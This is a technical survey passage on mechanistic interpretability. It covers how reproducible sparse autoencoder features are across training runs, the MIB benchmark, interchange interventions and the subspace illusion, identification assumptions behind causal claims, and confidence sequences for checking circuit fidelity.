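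The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the unique solution. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many local optima of the SAE's loss function. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features, but only by assuming that the best dictionary is unique and that training reaches it.

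In simulations where the true features are known, SAEs sometimes recover them and sometimes don't. Song and colleagues used 16 true features in 8 dimensions. TopK SAEs recovered them with a score of 0.97, while a ReLU SAE scored 0.63, barely above the roughly 0.6 expected by chance in so small a space. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran larger simulations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per sample. TopK SAEs recovered a dictionary of 3,072 features almost perfectly (0.98), but scored only 0.18, close to chance, on a dictionary of 12,288. Recovery also fell when some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language. Choi and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to the simulation's setup explains why researchers drew opposite conclusions from earlier simulations.

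Two training runs can produce different dictionaries that are both accurate. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 features to represent 80 true ones, the dictionaries matched the true features with a score of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. Several learned features were acceptable matches for each true one, so different runs could learn different but equally valid sets.

Two training runs could learn identical dictionaries and still lead to different interpretations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features. In the example with a, b and c, one encoder could describe a + b with two features and another with one. A researcher who wants to know which features were active on a particular prompt therefore needs to compare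 both the activations and the decoder vectors between runs.

### Reappearance across 96 runs

Comparing two SAEs shows only whether each feature reappeared once. A 75% match rate could mean that every feature has a 75% chance of reappearing, or that three quarters of them always reappear and the rest never do. Telling these cases apart requires more training runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. All 96 saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. The researchers chose one SAE as the anchor. For each of its features i, they counted the number Xᵢ of the other 95 SAEs that contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The estimated reappearance probability is

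p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

They called a feature stable if p̂ᵢ was at least 0.95, which means it reappeared in at least 91 of the 95 other runs, and unstable if p̂ᵢ was at most 0.05, which means it reappeared in at most 4.

The average probability was about 0.75. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The exact shares are less certain, because Gerasimov and colleagues report 52% stable and 10% unstable features in one place, and 45% and 8% elsewhere for what seems to be the same setup. Either way, the result is more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, partly because the test is easier to pass, since it ignores the encoder and accepts any nearest neighbour.

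Stable and unstable features also tend to represent different things. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable features often mention spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features but only 11% of descriptions of stable features, which more often mention phrases or grammatical roles. In a balanced test of 100 features, GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions.

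### Masking stable and unstable features

To test whether unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen features to zero and measured the drop in explained variance, which is the share of the variation in GPT-2's activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. They also replaced GPT-2's real activations with the resulting reconstructions and measured the change in its next-word prediction error.

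Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still made little difference to either measure, while removing the stable ones did substantially more damage. The researchers also tested a scale correction, which restored the reconstruction to its original length.

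Most of the useful signal is therefore in the features that reappear. This is reassuring for someone who uses an SAE to summarise what a layer usually does, but less so for someone looking for a rare behaviour. Both measures average over ordinary text, so a feature that matters a great deal in a few unusual contexts would hardly affect either measure.

### Reproducible subspaces

A feature can fail to reappear even if the new dictionary represents the same information, because two dictionaries can span the same subspace with different axes. For example, one dictionary may have three perpendicular directions, and another may have a direction that lies equally close to all three. That direction's cosine similarity with each is 1/√3, or 0.58, so it counts as unmatched at a threshold of 0.7, even though the three together can reproduce it exactly.

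Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They first measured the effective rank of each group of features, which estimates how many independent directions the group uses:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of decoder vectors, divided by the sum of all the singular values. The effective rank is 4 when four directions are equally important, and close to 1 when one direction dominates. In groups of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features.

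They then took the most important directions among one SAE's unstable features and found that these directions captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable features as of the first SAE's. A classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder vectors in one run also worked about as well in another. This suggests that the individual unstable features change with the seed but stay within largely the same region.

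That region is large, however. An effective rank of 59% to 65% corresponds to about 450 to 500 dimensions, and a random subspace of 500 dimensions would capture about 65% of an average vector's squared length. The overlap is therefore more informative when it involves only a few leading directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to show that SAE features can be unstable simply because different runs choose different axes within the same plane. They built data from 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, even though the plane itself was reproducible. They note that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises in the same way.

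Independent evidence suggests that some concepts need more than one direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that the months of the year form a ring in Mistral-7B's activations, which an ordinary SAE splits among many features. It also proves that with an L1 penalty, adding a redundant direction can lower the loss even when the existing ones already span the concept, so the penalty can favor splitting. But the proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which Gerasimov and colleagues used for their subspace results.

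### The effect of SAE type and training data

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs overlap more between seeds than TopK SAEs, even when about the same number of features are active. Gerasimov and colleagues agree, but their results also show a drawback. The table gives their figures for GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 features.

| SAE type | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
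|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. At similar sparsity, the autoencoder types with more stable features explain less of the variance.

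Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with TopK ahead of ReLU. Their ReLU dictionaries contained many features that were almost never active and rarely matched. PW-MCC gives these the same weight as frequently active ones, so they lower the average. Choi and colleagues found many near-copies in ReLU dictionaries, and these can raise the average because every copy counts as a match if its direction reappears in another run. The comparison therefore depends on how many dead and duplicate features each SAE has, and it would be clearer if researchers reported these counts with every consistency score.

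Longer training reduces the share of unstable features, but only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens, that share levelled off at about 8%.

Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether an SAE has trained long enough. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B came close to the reference's reconstruction quality with 25 to 50 million tokens. But by Paulo and Belrose's strict test, only 2% of features matched at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

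At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of features, though few passed the similarity threshold. A shared partner is weak evidence by itself that two features are the same. In one example from a ReLU SAE, both matchings paired a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

These figures may overstate how well features match across independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably shared a seed. Paulo and Belrose point to a similar problem with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. All of its SAEs started from the same seed, which probably made features from neighbouring layers look easier to match than they are.

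### Pooling features from several runs

If some features reappear reliably, a researcher can build a dictionary from them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. They then briefly tuned the resulting SAE on about 2 million tokens.

The resulting SAE had far fewer unstable features and explained about as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. Its average score for automatic descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and its score for finding a known concept with a single feature rose from 0.656 to 0.673. Scores on two tests of whether removing features has a targeted effect fell slightly, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

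The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one, although fairly small pools were enough to show the benefit. Tuning also undid some of the gain, because some features moved towards directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. Selecting for reappearance also favours common features, so a pooled dictionary may be a poor choice for finding rare ones.

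### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook tried a remedy that takes less compute, which is to add a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights (an L2 penalty). They tested it on Pythia-70M with three seeds. Among live features, the share that passed the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering by adding a feature's direction changed the text in the expected way in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%.

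But about 90% of the features died, and the SAEs used for steering had 1,699 live features left out of 16,384. That means 35% is about 600 shared features, compared with at most about 330 before, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage did.

The steering result has a similar weakness. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 live features from each SAE but could steer only those with a valid description. All 300 had one without the penalty, but only 185 did with it. If the other 115 counted as failures, the success rate with the penalty would be 72 out of 900, or 8.0%, only slightly above the 6.3% without it.

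Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from making the dictionary smaller, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might learn similar ones, but they did not test this. If they are right, it would make sense to choose a smaller dictionary from the start, at the risk of losing features that someone needs.

### Replacing the encoder

Another approach targets the encoder, which determines the active features in a single step. In one of Choi and colleagues' simulations, a ReLU SAE had learned the true dictionary almost perfectly, but its feature activations correlated at only 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping the dictionary fixed and optimising the activations separately for each input raised the correlation to 0.98.

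Their method, ConSDL, does this throughout training. For every input x, it finds the non-negative activations a that minimise

½‖x − W_dec a − b_dec‖² + λ‖a‖₁

It then re-estimates the sizes of the nonzero activations without the L1 penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and updates the dictionary. Another penalty discourages features that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

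Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on four small vision and language models, using three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. Across training runs with different random seeds, ConSDL's decoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.84, and its feature activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the other six, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best competitor on each measure. So ConSDL mainly makes the activations more consistent, which is the problem Nelson and colleagues identified. Training it takes more computation because it solves an optimisation problem for every input, and nobody has yet shown that the gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

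The experiments also show that optimising for consistency alone can produce duplicate features. Removing the penalty on similar directions raised ConSDL's decoder similarity on one vision model from 0.78 to 0.85, but it also raised the number of duplicates from one to 5,564 out of 12,288 features.

Nelson and colleagues changed the SAE itself. Their identifiable SAE allows negative activations, so one feature can represent two opposite directions, and it is designed to learn dictionaries in which features that occur together are clearly distinct. They report better stability and reconstruction than with standard TopK SAEs. However, in Choi and colleagues' comparison, identifiable SAEs had many dead features in some settings.

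Dalili and Mahdavi instead use an SAE that activates small groups of directions together, so one group can represent the whole ring of months. On GPT-2, a group chosen for detecting a family of concepts, such as weekdays, identified the specific member 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the best ordinary SAE given the same number of directions. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and automatic descriptions fit the groups less well, perhaps because one group covers several related meanings. If unstable features are arbitrary axes within a stable subspace, groups like these should reappear more reliably than single features, but testing that would require a way to match whole subspaces between training runs.

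## Tests of causal validity by intervention

A feature that reappears in every training run may still have no effect on the model's output. To find out, a researcher has to change the feature, or other component in the finding, and measure how the output changes. Testing for necessity, sufficiency and specificity requires a different intervention for each.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

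Overwriting a component's clean activation tests whether the component is necessary for a behaviour, and restoring that activation in a run on the counterfactual input tests whether the component is sufficient. To test whether a whole circuit is sufficient, a researcher replaces every activation outside it and checks whether the behaviour remains.

To test specificity, a researcher repeats the intervention on questions whose answers should stay the same. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable dataset called RAVEL, which contains questions about the country, continent and language of cities. If a direction encodes only the continent, then copying its value from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris should change the model's answer for the continent to Asia but leave its answer for the language as French. Copying the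 whole activation would probably change the language too.

A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. For example, a component that helps the model write any fluent text is necessary for almost every behaviour. The results of all these tests also depend on the ablation settings, as the experiments on analysts' choices showed.

### Interchange interventions

These tests check whether a component matters. An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what the component represents. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this intervention with two-digit addition.

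1. Write the hypothesis as a small program with named variables. Here the program adds the units, stores a carry of 0 or 1, and then adds the tens and the carry.
2. Choose the part of the model's activations that might hold the carry.
3. Run the program on a base input, 17 + 25, but set the carry to its value for a counterfactual input, 30 + 47. The carry changes from 1 to 0, so the program outputs 32 instead of 42.
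4. Make the same swap in the model by copying the chosen part of the activations from its run on 30 + 47.
5. Check whether the model also outputs 32.

The prediction is informative because 32 is not the right answer to either problem. A patch with no effect would leave the output at 42, and a patch that copied the whole answer would give 77.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the model and the program give the same output after the swap. The table adds three invented pairs to the example.

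| Base input | Counterfactual input | Change in carry | Program after swap | Model after swap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 1 to 0 | 32 | 32 | yes |
| 30 + 47 | 17 + 25 | 0 to 1 | 87 | 87 | yes |
| 38 + 14 | 51 + 26 | 1 to 0 | 42 | 52 | no |
| 16 + 18 | 27 + 35 | none | 34 | 34 | yes |

The accuracy is 3/4. But both inputs in the last pair have a carry of 1, so a part of the model that had no effect on the output would also pass that test. A dataset full of such pairs would give high scores to almost any part of the model.

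Researchers rarely know in advance where a variable is stored. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the location by using gradient descent to find directions in the activations that make the swap produce the predicted output. DAS therefore optimizes directly for the intervention's success, and much of the debate below is about the consequences of that.

### The MIB benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method on their own tasks with their own metrics, which made methods hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built MIB (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) to standardize the tasks, counterfactual inputs and metrics. Its main tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all small by current standards.

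One track covers circuits. Faithfulness compares a circuit C with the full model N and with the model when every component is ablated, ∅:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

If the logit difference m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 with everything ablated, the faithfulness is 0.75.

The size limit for any single circuit is arbitrary, so MIB scores a method on circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. It plots faithfulness against size and computes two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness is 1, and 0 is best. If faithfulness is 1.2 over half the range of sizes and 0.8 over the other half, CPR is 1.0, the same as if faithfulness were 1 at every size, while CMD is 0.2. CPR rewards circuits that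 do the task better than the model does, so CMD is the better guide to whether a circuit matches the model.

Both areas mostly reflect large circuits, because circuits with up to 1% of the edges occupy only 1% of the size axis. In GPT-2 small, 1% is already about 325 edges. A method could therefore score well on CMD and still do badly on circuits of the size researchers usually publish.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. Exact patching, which it approximates, had an almost perfect CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where random circuits scored 0.72. One possible reason is that exact patching was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. Another is that it changes one edge at a time, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

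### SAE features and neurons

MIB's other track tests how well methods locate a variable such as the carry, with interchange accuracy as the score for most tasks. To compare SAE features with neurons (the individual numbers in an activation), Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select the best subset of each. The SAEs came from the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

In the carry experiment on Llama-3.1, the average accuracy across layers was 38% for SAE features, 47% for neurons and 54% for DAS. Mueller and colleagues and Arad and colleagues together report these averages for 16 combinations of model and variable. Neurons had a higher average than SAE features in all 16, though sometimes by only a percentage point or two. When each method could use its best layer, SAE features did slightly better than neurons in a few cases.

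This is strong evidence against using these SAEs to find a variable that the researcher has already defined. It is weaker evidence about using them to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, because researchers need a hypothesis before they can use the mask to select anything.

Low accuracy is also ambiguous. DAS reached only 65% accuracy for the carry in Llama-3.1, even at the best layer. The model may not use a carry, or it may store the carry in a form that DAS cannot find.

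### The BlackboxNLP shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran an open competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered the circuit track. One averaged the scores of several discovery methods, which raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the strongest general baseline and 2.30 for exact patching.

Another team re-estimated each edge's score on resampled data, dropped edges whose sign kept changing, and made other changes to how it selected edges. This matched or slightly improved on the best CMD in several cases, so a stability check can help find more faithful circuits. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, however, the team's CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

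In the variable track, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS during training. The simpler of its two versions raised average accuracy on RAVEL in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries, but accuracy for the carry variable stayed about the same. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. An intervention can succeed for the wrong reason even without such flexibility.

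### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports a case on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads write a signal into the residual stream that mainly encodes whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair of names. The name mover heads read this signal a few layers later. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes almost nothing.

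Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for the signal in this MLP, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched in the value along each direction from a prompt with the names in the opposite order. A successful patch should reduce the logit difference favouring the correct name.

| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
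| The learned direction | 46.7% reduction | 140.7% reduction |
| Only the part of it that the relevant later computation reads | 13.5% reduction | 127.5% reduction |
| The entire activation | 8% increase | 123.6% reduction |

A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the wrong name had a higher logit than the right one. In the MLP, replacing the activation along one direction removed almost half of the logit difference, even though replacing the entire layer's activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased the difference.

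The illusion arises from how the MLP passes on its results. A matrix reduces its 3,072 hidden activations to 768 values before they enter the residual stream, so changing the activations along any of at least 2,304 independent directions has no effect on later computation.

1. Some direction differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected.
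2. Another direction could change the output but hardly differs between the prompts. They call it dormant.
3. DAS learns a direction halfway between the two.
4. Patching measures the difference between the prompts along this mixed direction, which comes from the disconnected part, and then moves the activation along the whole mixed direction. This also moves the dormant part, which changes the output.

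A patch can produce the expected output without changing the value that normally carries the signal. For example, a network could turn an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and output twice the second value plus the third, which is just x. The first value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Patching the direction halfway between the first two from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

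Overfitting does not explain the GPT-2 result, because the test sentences used new names and templates. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

The same thing happened with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when the disconnected part of that direction was removed. Makelov and colleagues also showed that these patches are closely related to a popular method that edits facts by slightly changing an MLP's weights. This would explain why such edits can work in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

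### Is it really an illusion?

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had helped to develop DAS, argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argued that the examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The three-number network gives the reply some support. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the axes of its hidden layer makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal, without changing the output. The network's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

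They answer that real models have distinct components. Attention heads and MLPs seem to perform different functions, and any rotation that made the MLP direction legitimate would have to mix activations from both. They also consider whether the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely to be true of every MLP along the path, and the result with random weights supports this view. But they concede that there is no settled definition of the true explanation, so calling the effect an "illusion" depends partly on which components one judges to be natural units.

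Regardless of that judgement, a researcher can remove the disconnected part and repeat the patch, as in the table above. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because no signal can bypass it.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues endorse has a larger effect (140.7%) than the entire residual stream (123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that such results are common and mostly come from the training objective.

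Let Δ be the change in an activation between two inputs, and w the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

Patching the whole activation changes the output by w · Δ. If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each one separately add up to this total. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

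Suppose patching changes an activation by Δ = (1, 0), and the output depends linearly on the activation, with weights w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching only the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This second case is the subspace illusion, which is the extreme form of a more general inflation in the effects of patching a single direction.

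DAS usually trains with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, so it favours directions with inflated effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, starting with the model's last activation before the output. Patching that whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large. When they changed only the loss, so that it trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, DAS typically came within 3% of that effect.

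In six small models, patching the direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. For a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 produced about a tenth of the effect of replacing the input, while patching only the DAS direction produced 86% of it. Almost all of the DAS effect disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention patterns fixed, so the direction worked mainly by changing where the model attended. At 4,300 locations, patching the DAS direction had an effect, usually a small one, even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect.

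Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting the effect of the whole activation beside every learned effect. If the learned effect is larger, the excess is not extra evidence that the model stores the variable there. If the whole activation has no effect, the learned effect is not evidence that the model uses that location. This check would have flagged the MLP direction, but it measures only the size of an effect, not whether a direction represents the right variable. It is less suited to RAVEL, where a good direction should score higher than the whole activation, because the whole activation also changes attributes that should stay fixed.

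### Activations outside the normal range

In the three-number network, the middle value is 0 for every input, but the patch sets it to 2. The network never enters this state on its own, so its output there may show little about how it normally works.

MIB patches in activations from real inputs partly to avoid this problem, since each replaced component then takes a value it could really have. But the combination of values can still be abnormal, because patching part of an activation, or whole activations at only some positions, mixes two runs. On a sentiment task in Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the activations at just the adjective and the verb. At two layers, this changed the output about 20% more than replacing the entire input did.

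Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a 2026 paper by Grant and colleagues that separates harmless abnormal activations, which depart from normal in directions that do not affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. An activation's distance from normal data is therefore a poor measure of how harmful it is, because a small change that activates a hidden pathway can alter the model's answer even when a large change in a harmless direction would not.

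### Why unrestricted alignment maps prove nothing

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind interchange interventions. Under this theory, a program correctly summarizes a model if swapping a variable's value in the program always has the same result as swapping the corresponding part of the model. An alignment map specifies that correspondence by converting an activation into new coordinates, one or more of which stand for the variable. It can also convert the coordinates back.

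DAS restricts the map to a rotation. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, a 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues showed that causal abstraction becomes vacuous when the map is unrestricted. The addition example suggests why. Suppose the model's activations are different for every addition problem. A sufficiently flexible map could compute the carry for 17 + 25 and store it in its own coordinate. When the researcher changes that coordinate from 1 to 0, the reverse map could return the model's normal activation for 12 + 20. The model would then output 32, as the hypothesis predicts, even if it never computes a carry.

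If the map between the model and the program can do the computation itself, almost any program that gives the right answers can get perfect interchange accuracy, so a perfect score does not favour one program over another. The map must be too simple to do this, but how simple depends on an assumption about how models store information, which interchange accuracy cannot test.

### Different explanations that pass the same tests

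Restricting the map may still leave more than one explanation. In the three-number network, the working value and the mixed direction both have an interchange accuracy of 100%, and testing more input pairs would not distinguish them.

Méloux and colleagues found the same problem when they enumerated the possible explanations of very small networks that compute logical functions. They found the many perfect circuits already mentioned, and they also searched in the opposite direction, starting with candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that matched them under intervention. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm matched several parts of it.

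Two explanations of the same network can pass the same intervention tests and still be incompatible. Suppose a network computes whether exactly one of A and B is true. It might compute "A or B" and "A and B" and then combine them, or it might compute "A without B" and "B without A" and combine those. Both algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. If both explanations pass every test, the tests do not show which steps the network takes. This result comes from tiny networks, so it proves that the problem can occur but does not show how common it is in language models.

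### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers routinely overlook the gap between validation and identification. A validation score measures what happened when the researcher intervened. Identification requires a reason to think that only the proposed mechanism could have produced that result, and such a reason always rests on assumptions.

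Claims based on activation patching rest on three assumptions: the circuit includes every pathway that matters, patching does not activate other pathways, and the chosen metric captures the behaviour. The subspace illusion violates the second assumption but still produces a good patching score. Claims about SAE features need different assumptions, such as that the dictionary recovers the model's own features instead of one of many possible sets. The retraining experiments give reason to doubt this.

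Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of these assumptions. Five papers used a validation score as causal support without distinguishing validation from causal evidence, and three others did so with caveats. The remaining two, both critiques of existing methods, clearly distinguished them. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and a single coder assessed them, so the counts illustrate the problem but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

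A larger audit of 30 papers adds less evidence than it seems to, because its two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. They also found no section on assumptions in any of the 30, but the material they saw would not normally reveal one.

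The proposed remedy is a disclosure rule that would require a paper to state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and on what basis, to list its assumptions with the evidence for each, to test at least one, and to explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. In the IOI paper, for example, Wang and colleagues reported that removing the name movers activates backup heads, which bears directly on the assumption about other pathways. Readers would have learned from a disclosure section how much of the causal claim depended on that assumption. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could fill such sections with boilerplate, so requiring authors to test an assumption is probably more useful than requiring them to list their assumptions.

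### Matching claims to evidence

A related proposal, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), applies computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to a model's refusal of harmful requests. The ladder ranks questions from association to intervention to counterfactuals, and evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level.

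| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
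| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular jailbreak? | The change would have worked on this prompt | The change would work on other prompts |

By this standard, a verbal label that accurately predicts when an SAE feature is active is still only associational evidence. Ablating a circuit gives interventional evidence that the circuit affects the behaviour, but does not show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

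A researcher can run a model on the same prompt twice and change one activation the second time. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without controlled supervision, which therefore seems too pessimistic for claims about a specific change to the activations. Claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had judged the request harmful, are harder to verify because the researcher first has to know which change in the activations corresponds to that judgement.

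### Confidence bounds that survive repeated checking

Even a well-chosen test needs enough data, and researchers often decide they have enough by looking at the results while an experiment is running and stopping once they seem clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a sample size fixed in advance. If a researcher checks it repeatedly and stops at a favourable moment, it will miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

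*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the interval with a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. The probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%, so the researcher can check the interval after every prompt and stop at any time.

The method first requires a precise target θ, the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. The simplest sequence divides the permitted error δ (here 0.05) among all possible sample sizes:

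δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

interval after n tests = observed average ± √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n))

The shares δₙ add up to δ, so the chance that any interval ever misses the true value is at most 5%. This guarantee requires a wider interval. After 2,000 tests, the margin is about 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval with a fixed sample size.

A second construction recovers most of that loss when the scores vary little. For each candidate value m of the average, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against m. Each score Yₜ multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λₜ(Yₜ − m), where λₜ is a bet chosen from earlier results. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rules out every m against which the gambler reaches 20 units.

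Asiaee applied both constructions to circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, scoring each circuit by the share of the clean logit difference that patching recovers. A circuit of 13 heads scored 0.972 on average. The betting method took 102 tests to confirm a recovery of at least 0.90, while the simpler method took 1,875. The score has to stay between 0 and 1, so a patch that overshoots the clean result counts as perfect recovery. This hides the kind of excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured.

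A researcher can also sample more heavily from interventions that seem likely to fail, and weight the scores to avoid biasing the result. Each score's weight is the intervention's probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the new sampling plan, so an intervention sampled twice as often counts half as much. This helps find failures, but it can make a good result slower to confirm. In one experiment on a network that recognises handwritten digits, it raised the number of tests from 64 to 131.

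The guarantee covers only the stated distribution of interventions. For one simplified version of the digit network, agreement with the original was 99.0% when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% when the chance was 50%. The guarantee also covers only a target chosen in advance. Someone who tests 20 circuits and reports the best needs a correction, such as allowing each circuit a twentieth of the total error probability.

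Asiaee states that the method solves estimation but leaves identification open. On IOI, the betting method confirmed a recovery of at least 0.95 for all five circuits in the experiment, which had 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads. More data would narrow the intervals further but would not show which of the five, if any, is the mechanism the model uses.

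## Whether the scores themselves can be trusted

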